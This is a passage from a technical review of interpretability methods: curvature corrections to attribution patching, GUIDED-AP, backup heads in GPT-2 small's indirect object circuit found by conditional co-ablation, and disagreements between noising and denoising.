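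The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation's coordinates. dᵀHd measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L along the path, the remainder is at most L‖d‖³/6, where ‖d‖ is the length of *d*. Halving *d* cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

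Zhang and Wang add the quadratic term to the estimate without building the full matrix H. A first backward pass gives the gradient ∇M(a). Differentiating the dot product of this gradient with the fixed vector *d* gives the Hessian-vector product Hd, and taking the dot product of Hd with *d* gives dᵀHd. In their measurements, this took about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. For example, if M(z) = sigmoid(z) and a patch moves z from 2 to −8, M falls by 0.88. The gradient alone predicts a fall of 1.05, which is close, but adding the quadratic term raises the prediction to 5.05 because the curve bends sharply at z = 2 and then flattens out. Zhang and Wang address this by splitting the patch into K equal steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at the start of each. Five steps bring the prediction here to 0.92. Under their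 smoothness assumption, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

### Curvature at the component and downstream

A simpler correction would use only the curvature at the component itself, adding ½f″(z)d² for a neuron with input z and activation function f. Zhang and Wang compared f″(z) with the curvature of the full network in three models. The full-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting with f″(z) produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how later layers respond to the patch.

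The chain rule shows why the local term isn't enough. Let g(f(z)) be the output measure as a function of the neuron's output. Its second derivative with respect to z is

g′ · f″ + g″ · (f′)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature, scaled by how strongly its output affects the final measure. The second comes from the curvature of the later layers. The simple correction omits both the second term and the factor g′ in the first. A neuron can have a sharply curved activation function but hardly affect the output, so the failure of the simple correction doesn't establish which term is larger.

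For attention heads, Zhang and Wang's conclusion holds almost by definition, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map and all the curvature must therefore lie downstream. For neurons, their measurements suggest the opposite. Exact patching gives the same result whether a neuron is patched before or after its activation function, but the median error of attribution patching in Pythia-410M was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. Only the activation function lies between the two points, so it seems to cause most of the error found before it. A researcher can avoid that part of the error without extra computation by taking the gradient after the function, as Kramár and colleagues did.

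### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were the indirect object task, factual completion, and a greater-than task in which the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They swapped names in the indirect object task and replaced one early token with a random one in the other two. They measured the log-probability of the correct token.

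Their main error figure is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. The table gives seven of the 14 combinations, with errors in percent.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, head by head, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
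| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, one step removes a third of the error and five steps remove most of it. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to overshooting, since the activation changes in that model are too large for a single expansion. Five steps bring the error slightly below its starting point.

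Across the 14 combinations, one step reduces the error on the five most important heads by a median of about a quarter. Zhang and Wang write that this reduction is 72% to 90%, but those figures match their table of median error over all heads, most of which matter little.

Both the stepwise correction and head-by-head integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the steps get finer. But on the factual tasks in Pythia-410M, they end up within about half a point of each other and 64% away from the exact patch. On the indirect object task in the same model, increasing integrated gradients from 10 steps to 35 raised the error from 17.26% to 18.47%. Zhang and Wang don't explain the remaining error. The estimates and the reference may not have measured exactly the same swap. That seems more likely than the output changing too abruptly along the path for either method to follow, since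 two different approximations would then be unlikely to agree so closely. Whatever the cause, the agreement between the two corrections isn't evidence that either is right.

They also reran AtP* on Pythia-410M. The median error over all heads was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for one step of their own correction. This is a weak test of AtP* because they patched the outputs of heads, whereas its softmax fix applies to queries and keys. They also describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, but in the original procedure Kramár and colleagues block one whole layer at a time.

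### Head L4H11

The most instructive single case is L4H11, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. Averaged over 50 prompts, its exact patching effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, less than a quarter of that, and ranked the head 27th. The circuit Wang and colleagues published has 26 heads, so a researcher who kept the top 26 by attribution patching would have missed L4H11 by one place.

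Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The corrected list contains all of the top 15 heads by exact patching, while the uncorrected list contains 93% of them. The correction hardly changes the overall ranking, whose rank correlation with exact patching goes from 0.568 to 0.567. It therefore matters mainly for deciding which heads belong to the circuit.

Even so, the corrected estimate is only about half of the true effect. The quadratic term contributed 0.230 and left 0.361 unexplained, so for this head the higher-order terms together were larger than the first-order term, which the method assumes is dominant. Zhang and Wang observe that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations, because swapping names changes those activations a lot. They call L4H11 a duplicate token head. Their role labels need some caution, since in the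 same appendix they call L9H9 a negative name mover and L10H7 a name mover, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of this term divided by the size of the original estimate:

R = |dᵀHd| / (2 |∇M(a) · d|)

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the name. A score near zero means curvature has little effect along the patch, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For L4H11 the score is 0.230/0.174, or 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The estimate was indeed unreliable, but the actual error was 3.4 times the estimate, larger than the score indicated.

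On 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off (precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were off by more than half, so rechecking every flagged estimate takes about two and a half times as many checks as a perfect detector would require.

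Most of the confusion between reliable and unreliable estimates involves components with small effects. Zhang and Wang sorted components into quarters by the size of their exact effect. Outside the lowest quarter, a randomly chosen unreliable estimate scored higher than a randomly chosen reliable one more than 97% of the time.

The score also helps decide where to apply the correction. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components with scores of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. On a perfectly flat plateau, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the correction adds nothing. Zhang and Wang treat a zero estimate as having an infinite score, so the component still gets flagged, but detecting its effect requires a patch that moves the activation off the plateau.

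### The cost of correcting one component

Once a researcher has a list of doubtful components, they can patch them exactly instead of correcting their estimates. Zhang and Wang mostly compare their running times with those of integrated gradients, which they put at about 25 GPU-days per task for an eight-billion-parameter model. The more relevant comparison here is with exact patching, which takes far less compute than head-by-head integrated gradients.

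Their correction would take even less compute if one Hessian-vector product covered all components at once, and an appendix to the paper describes doing that. But when H is multiplied by the changes in all components together, the entry for component *i* contains its own quadratic term plus a cross term for its interaction with every other component *j*. Only its own term belongs in an estimate of what patching *i* alone would do. In follow-up work from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the combined size of a head's cross terms with its own curvature for the indirect object task in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152.

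Separate products for each component avoid the mixing but are slow. In the same model, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. (The exact patches ran in batches of 16 and the products one at a time, which accounts for much of the difference.)

### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues therefore based their own correction, GUIDED-AP, on exact patches. Each exact patch measures one component's true effect, which shows how far off its estimate was. If errors are similar across components, these measurements can also improve the estimates for components without an exact patch.

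On a single prompt, the method works on one MLP layer at a time, using 256 exact patches. It ranks the neurons by the size of their estimates, splits them into eight equal groups and patches eight neurons from each. It then adds the median error of these 64 neurons to the estimate of every neuron it leaves unmeasured. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates. The correction helps when most errors have the same sign. If three estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, adding 0.03 to each leaves errors of at most 0.01. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, their median is about zero and the correction has almost no effect.

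The comparison method ran for the same time but patched only the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP's average error was lower than the comparison method's by 17% on the indirect object task, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

The next table compares it with other methods on the indirect object task in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error here is the total absolute error over all neurons in a layer divided by their total absolute effect, so it isn't comparable with the top-five errors above.

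| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Curvature correction of 256 neurons, one step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Curvature correction of 256 neurons, five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

In this implementation, five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of the entire layer. GUIDED-AP is clearly the better choice when only a few seconds of compute are available. But attribution patching was already within 1.5% on this measure, and both GUIDED-AP and the comparison method found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The gain therefore matters much more for measuring the effects of thousands of neurons accurately than for finding the few that drive a behaviour.

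The 64 sampled neurons have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the resulting shift made the remaining estimates worse in eight of nine settings. It nearly doubled the error on the indirect object task in Gemma-2-9B.

A second version of the method corrects its estimates using errors measured on earlier prompts from the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts and recorded the average error for each head they measured. They then used that error to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on 100 new prompts, without any exact patching on those prompts. On factual completion, the correction cut the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. On the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. They could not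 establish a gain on subject–verb agreement in either model.

They trace the harmful case to how they chose which heads to measure. On each calibration prompt they patched the heads with the largest estimates, so a head's recorded errors come from prompts on which its estimate was unusually large. Its average error over all prompts may be smaller or have the opposite sign. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Measuring randomly chosen heads on each prompt would remove this bias, but would use many patches on heads with small effects.

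Calibration also takes time. Zhang and colleagues project that correcting averages makes up for that time after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts in the settings where it helps. For an analysis of 100 prompts, which is closer to the size of many circuit studies, spending the same time on more exact patches gave better results in every setting.

### Exact patching as the reference

These error figures measure the difference from exact patching, so even a perfect correction would reproduce exact patching's mistakes. With noising, it would still give both inputs of the OR gate a score of zero, and it would miss a head that signals repetition when both prompts repeat a name.

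Kramár and colleagues acknowledge two further problems with their reference. Some components had a real effect only on particular prompts, such as those with a certain name, and averaging over many prompts makes these components look unimportant. Exact patching also gives a component less weight when later components compensate for the patch. GradDrop may partly counteract this, because one of its estimates leaves out the layer that compensates. A score that included the component's effect before compensation would differ more from the exact patching result, and the difference would appear as error in Zhang and Wang's tables.

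## Backup heads that single-head ablation misses in GPT-2 small

The two zeros on the OR gate have a counterpart in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads write most of the right answer on the indirect object task, but removing all three barely hurts performance because other heads compensate. Wang and colleagues discovered these backup heads only after tracing most of the circuit with measurements on the intact model.

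### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Their circuit has seven groups of heads. The table describes them for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
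| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Pass on the same position by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry that position to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
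| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Affect the answer more once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, they ran the model on the original sentence, replaced that head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held every other head at its original output. Any change in the logit difference therefore reached the output without passing through another head, though it could pass through the MLP blocks.

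Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 in this way lowered the logit difference a good deal, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. The three helpful heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights. The name was among the top five resulting logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign reversed, the figure for the two harmful heads was 98%.

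The next step was to find what directs the name movers' attention. Path patching into their queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, and patching all four together moved attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Path patching into the inputs of the S-inhibition heads then identified the duplicate token and induction heads, and repeating this for the induction heads identified the previous token heads. One of the previous token heads is L4H11, which attribution patching badly underestimated in Zhang and Wang's test.

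Wang and colleagues also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They patched in outputs from prompts that changed the position of the repeated name, its identity or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is inverted, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. The two signals thus contribute almost independently, and position matters more than the name itself.

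### Removing the name movers

Several groups contained heads with the same job, so Wang and colleagues looked for redundant heads they had missed. When they mean-ablated the three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They measured direct effects again with the name movers still ablated and found that heads with small effects in the intact model were now the main contributors.

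Path patching revealed the name movers because it holds the other heads fixed, so none of them can make up for the change. It didn't reveal the backups because they contribute little directly while the name movers are working. To find them, the researchers had to repeat path patching with the name movers ablated.

The backup heads do not all behave alike. They are the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, a cut-off that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. Only L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 copy both names, L11H2 favours the wrong name, and L9H7 attends to the second "John". After the knockout, one of the two negative name movers also lowered the right answer less than before, and the other, L10H7, began to raise it.

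A circuit can do well on the faithfulness test without the backup heads. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter completeness test, which requires the circuit and the full model to have similar logit differences after any set of heads K is removed from both. The completeness test that Chen and colleagues used corresponds to setting K to the whole circuit. The smaller circuit fails when K is a whole group of heads, because the full model has substitutes that the circuit lacks.

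The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a greedy search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The published circuit is therefore incomplete, although many later papers treat it as the correct answer.

### Joint and summed effects

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the redundancy between name movers and backups, using zero ablation on 96 prompts from a single sentence template. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57, lower than the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found across 15 templates. The table shows how much ablation reduced this difference.

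| Heads removed | Sum of single-head effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together has almost twice the effect of the single ablations summed. Within each group, though, the joint effect is close to the sum. A researcher who knew only the three name movers and ablated them together would have found no sign of redundancy. Comparing joint and summed effects detects an OR gate when both inputs are known, so it works only if the ablated set includes the backup heads.

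The model isn't a pure OR gate either. With all eleven heads gone, the logit difference is still 1.27, about half its original value.

Gong and colleagues also added up what each group writes directly towards "Mary" rather than "John".

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.17, so slightly more than half of the compensation comes from outside the backup list. Part of the other heads' gain is presumably the weakening of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues saw. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such shifts release a coupling already active in the intact model rather than switch on a dormant one.

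### Measuring each head twice

To find backups without testing every combination of heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect before and after removing the heads it might replace. They call this conditional co-ablation. The analyst first chooses a primary set S, here the three name movers, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits, z₀.
2. Remove one candidate head u, rerun the model, and record the change in the logits, d(u) = z₀ − z(u).
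3. Put u back, remove all of S, and store the new logits, z(S).
4. Remove S and u together and record d(u | S) = z(S) − z(S, u), the effect of u once S is gone.
5. Reduce each of the two changes to a single size, E, and rank the candidates by growth, E(d(u | S)) − E(d(u)).

The size of a change is its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts:

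E(d) = Σᵢ pᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, dᵢ is the change in its logit, and d̄ is the weighted average change. Shifting every logit equally leaves the output probabilities unchanged, and such a change has size zero. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. For 141 candidate heads the procedure takes 284 forward passes, about twice as many as single-head ablation.

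In the toy examples, with *a* as the primary component and *b* as the candidate, the sign of the change in *b*'s effect when *a* is removed identifies the gate. In the OR gate, the effect of removing *b* grows from 0 to 1. In the AND gate it shrinks from 1 to 0, and in the SUM gate it stays at 0.5.

Denoising *b* also measures *b* without a working *a*, but it puts the rest of the network in the corrupted state too. Conditional co-ablation removes only the chosen heads, so in GPT-2 small the S-inhibition heads still supply the information that a backup needs to pick the right name.

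### Why scores from the intact model can fail

Gong and colleagues prove that no amount of care with single-component scores solves the problem in general. Their proof constructs a model with a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*, both with activation 1. The output logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is a fixed direction in the logits, and q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone. The component *n* doesn't appear in the formula.

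While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is, so ablating *b* changes nothing and the gradient with respect to *b*, (1 − q) × w, is zero. Ablating *n* also changes nothing, and its gradient is zero. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score computed from these three quantities, including attribution patching and single ablation, must rank them equally. After the primary set is removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals *b*. Ablating *b* now removes w from the logits, while ablating *n* still has no effect.

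The proof covers only information about one component at a time. The mixed second derivative with respect to q and *b* is −w, so measuring their interaction would distinguish *b* from *n* without removing anything. Other evidence from the intact model can also help find real backup heads. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers, and this recovered the documented backups almost as well as their own method. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name did slightly better, but requires knowing what a name mover does.

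### How well it recovers the backups

Each method ranks the 141 heads that aren't name movers, with the eight documented backups as the right answers. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head from this set. Random ranking gives 0.5. The AtP* scores here use only the GradDrop correction.

| Effect measured by | Intact model | Name movers removed | Growth between the two |
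|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Conditional co-ablation is the top-right entry. The entries differ much more between columns than between rows, so on this task attribution patching misses the backup heads mostly because it measures them in the intact model, and only slightly because it approximates. Measuring heads only after the removal helps less than taking the difference between measurements before and after it, because heads that were already important still rank highly.

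Gong and colleagues also tested integrated gradients, which scored 0.581 on the intact model. Their version interpolates one attention layer at a time, so the name movers in layer 9 keep working while it scores the heads in layers 10 and 11. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the version that interpolates all components together. Under the formula above, that version would give *b* a positive score because its path passes through values of q below 1.

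An AUC of 0.941 is only slightly better than ranking heads by layer would achieve. All eight backups are in the last three layers, which contain only 33 of the 141 candidates, so ranking those 33 heads first, in random order, would already give an AUC of about 0.91. The comparison within these layers is more informative. There, conditional co-ablation has an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single ablation. Conditional co-ablation's top eight heads include four of the documented backups and its top 20 include about six, while single ablation's top 20 include none.

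The choice of replacement value matters too. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, single ablation rises to 0.753 and conditional co-ablation to 0.974.

The labels also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. Ranking heads by the growth of their direct effect, which comes closest to the original procedure, scores 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of labels without removing any heads, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five they found are documented backups, and the other two are L11H1 and L11H6. On these labels, conditional co-ablation scores 0.983 and single ablation scores 0.444. Choosing heads with small contributions partly explains the low score for single ablation, but not the high score for conditional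 co-ablation.

Some of the eight documented backup heads may not be backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them do not increase in effect when the name movers are removed, and Ahmad and colleagues detected no response in two.

### Removing the wrong heads

How well the growth scores recover the backup heads depends on which heads are removed. To test whether the scores reflected general damage to the model rather than a relationship with the name movers, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, drop in logit difference and size of output change. Removing these sets in their place gave an average AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 for the name movers. Removing the four S-inhibition heads gave 0.69.

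To test whether the selected heads compensate for the loss of the name movers, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze each method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57. Freezing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, and freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

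The top eight heads by AtP* include no documented backups, but freezing them caused a loss of 1.36. This is less surprising given that heads outside the backup list supply half of the compensation. A large loss from freezing therefore doesn't show that a method has found the documented backups.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers along with either the eight heads they had selected or the eight documented backups. On a typical prompt, the two logit differences were 0.99 apart. With random heads in place of the selected ones, the gap was 1.24, so the selected heads match the documented backups loosely.

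### Other mechanisms and other models

Backups had not been documented elsewhere, so Gong and colleagues had to use indirect tests. They tested four primary sets of heads in GPT-2 small (name mover, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token), with three prompt templates for each. After removing the primary set, they froze candidate heads one at a time and measured the extra damage. Growth scores correlated positively with this damage in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

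They then tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on predicting the second half of a repeated random sequence. In each model they chose four induction heads as the primary set and used each method to select ten more. They removed all 14 heads and divided the resulting damage by the damage from removing the same four plus ten random heads. The heads selected by conditional co-ablation gave a ratio above 1 in every model, ranging from 1.9 to 22.5.

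AtP* and attribution patching, which use only the intact model, did about as well as conditional co-ablation. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.7 for conditional co-ablation, 6.9 for AtP*, 6.6 for attribution patching and 4.2 for single ablation. Conditional co-ablation and AtP* beat single ablation only when Qwen2.5-7B is included. Without it, the averages are 3.6 for conditional co-ablation, 3.8 for AtP* and 4.4 for single ablation. Choosing any head that matters to the task raises a method's ratio, whether or not the head is a backup, so these results can't establish how well conditional co-ablation finds backups outside GPT-2 small.

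### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation requires the analyst to supply the primary set. Gong and colleagues treat how to find that set as a separate problem. The set doesn't have to be complete, since removing just one name mover still gives an AUC of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads does more harm. One unrelated head lowers the AUC to 0.92, and four lower it to 0.74.

Single ablation is a poor way to choose this set, because compensation hides the primary heads as well as their backups. The three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them one at a time lowers it by an average of only 0.10 each. An analyst studying a new behaviour needs evidence that compensation can't mask, such as direct effects measured with the other heads held fixed. For the induction tests, Gong and colleagues picked the primary heads by their attention patterns.

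## Patching the same heads from both sides

The three name movers look almost dispensable when removed one at a time, but they are the three most helpful heads in GPT-2 small when restored one at a time in a run on the corrupted prompt. Both procedures are exact patching, so approximation error can't explain the difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute it to the state of the rest of the network, which affects every patching result and whose effect a single patch can't separate out.

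### Four runs for each head

Noising and denoising a head involve four runs of the model. Let Y(r, h) be the logit difference when the rest of the network is in state r and the head is in state h, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one:

- Y(1, 1) is the ordinary clean run.
- Y(0, 0) is the ordinary corrupted run.
- Y(1, 0) is the noising run, a clean run with the head's corrupted value.
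- Y(0, 1) is the denoising run, a corrupted run with the head's clean value.

"The rest of the network" here means everything that reaches the residual stream without passing through the head, such as the output of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Later layers recompute in all four runs. The two patching effects and the difference between them are

denoising effect: P = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

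noising effect: N = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

interaction: I = N − P = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Noising therefore measures P + I. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call P the pure indirect effect. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes. The effect is indirect because the prompt change acts through the head, and pure because everything that bypasses the head keeps its corrupted value. When the rest of the network is clean, the head contributes less if the interaction is negative, as in the OR gate, and more if it is positive, as in the AND gate.

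Denoising and noising each measure a head's effect in one particular context, and the interaction is how much that effect depends on the context. Exchanging the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns P into −N, so the word "pure" is misleading if it implies that denoising isolates the head's own effect and noising contaminates it. Measuring the interaction for all 144 heads takes the same 290 forward passes per prompt pair as patching in both directions.

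### L9H9 and the reversed rankings

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran all four versions on 1,000 prompt pairs, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring the name mover L9H9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it 12th. The interaction is −2.281, almost as large in magnitude as the pure effect.

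The table gives the same figures for some other heads. Ranks run from 1 for the most helpful head to 144 for the most harmful.

| Head | Group | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 (3) | +0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
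| L9H0 | Backup | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

L9H6 is an even more extreme case than L9H9. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that this name mover is one of the three most harmful heads in the model.

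L9H9's clean output already contains "Mary", the result of the earlier heads' work, which partly explains its result. Patching that output into the corrupted run supplies the finished answer. In the clean run, other heads also supply "Mary", and the negative name movers oppose it. L10H7 lowers the logits of names it attends to, and the corrupted prompt contains no "Mary", so L10H7 probably opposes L9H9 much more in the clean run. A measurement by Ahmad and colleagues fits this account. When they varied the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9, L10H7 responded seven times as strongly as any other circuit head in the last two layers. The four-run formula alone doesn't identify which other parts produce the interaction.

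Noising also lowers the ranks of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. L10H10 falls from 4th by denoising to 20th by noising, L10H6 from 5th to 15th, L10H1 from 6th to 21st, and L9H0 from 12th to 128th. L9H0's large drop means little because its effect is close to zero in both directions. The other three still rank in the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit.

Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads between 2nd and 26th, but denoising keeps only L5H5 in the top 26 and ranks the others as low as 139th. L4H11, the head that attribution patching underestimated, has a denoising effect of 0.001.

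These are averages over many prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect itself, so a single prompt pair can easily give a misleading result.

### What the prompt pair allows a head to do

Denoising could hardly have found the early heads with these corrupted prompts. Even if restoring L5H5 fully repaired the position signal and shifted the name movers' attention away from the name at that position, the name movers would still have no "Mary" to copy, because the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". The logit difference between the two names would therefore barely change. Hanna and colleagues' corrupted prompts change only the second "John" and leave both original names in the sentence, so denoising should show a larger effect for the early heads there.

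*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends testing both sufficiency, by denoising, and necessity, by noising, because a patch that changes the output doesn't establish that the output depends on that component. But a finding of insufficiency may hold only for the kind of sentence tested. Restoring L5H5 is insufficient in a sentence that lacks both names, but it might do much more in one that contains them.

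Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the conditions under which the two directions agree. Let δₕ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δᵣ the change in the rest of the residual stream at that point. If the later computation is smooth, then

I = δₕᵀ H̄ δᵣ

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the head's output doesn't change, if the rest of the stream doesn't change, or if the effects of the two changes simply add. It is zero in most of the compiled models used as benchmarks for this last reason. In GPT-2 small, the average interaction of six heads grew roughly in a straight line as the patched value moved from clean to corrupted.

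The leading error in attribution patching, ½dᵀHd, also involves second derivatives, but it includes only the head's own change, which can be much smaller than the change in the rest of the stream. A gradient estimate can therefore be accurate for a head that interacts strongly with the rest of the stream, and improving that estimate does not reduce the difference between the noising and denoising results.

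To compare the two directions across tasks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by each and correlated the rankings.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gender cue changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
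| Greater-than | Final digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | Final digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They conclude that agreement depends on how similar the two prompts are. The number of edited words is a poor measure of similarity, because the greater-than task edits only two digits and still gives a low correlation. Rank correlations also exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because most heads have effects near zero, where tiny differences can change their order.

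High agreement can also mean that the prompt pair fails to test part of the mechanism. When the two names are swapped, noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with unrelated names. Both prompts repeat a name, so the output of these heads hardly changes, δₕ is close to zero, and their noising effect, denoising effect and interaction are all small. A researcher could wrongly conclude from the agreement between two exact methods that the induction heads don't matter.

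### Interactions between groups

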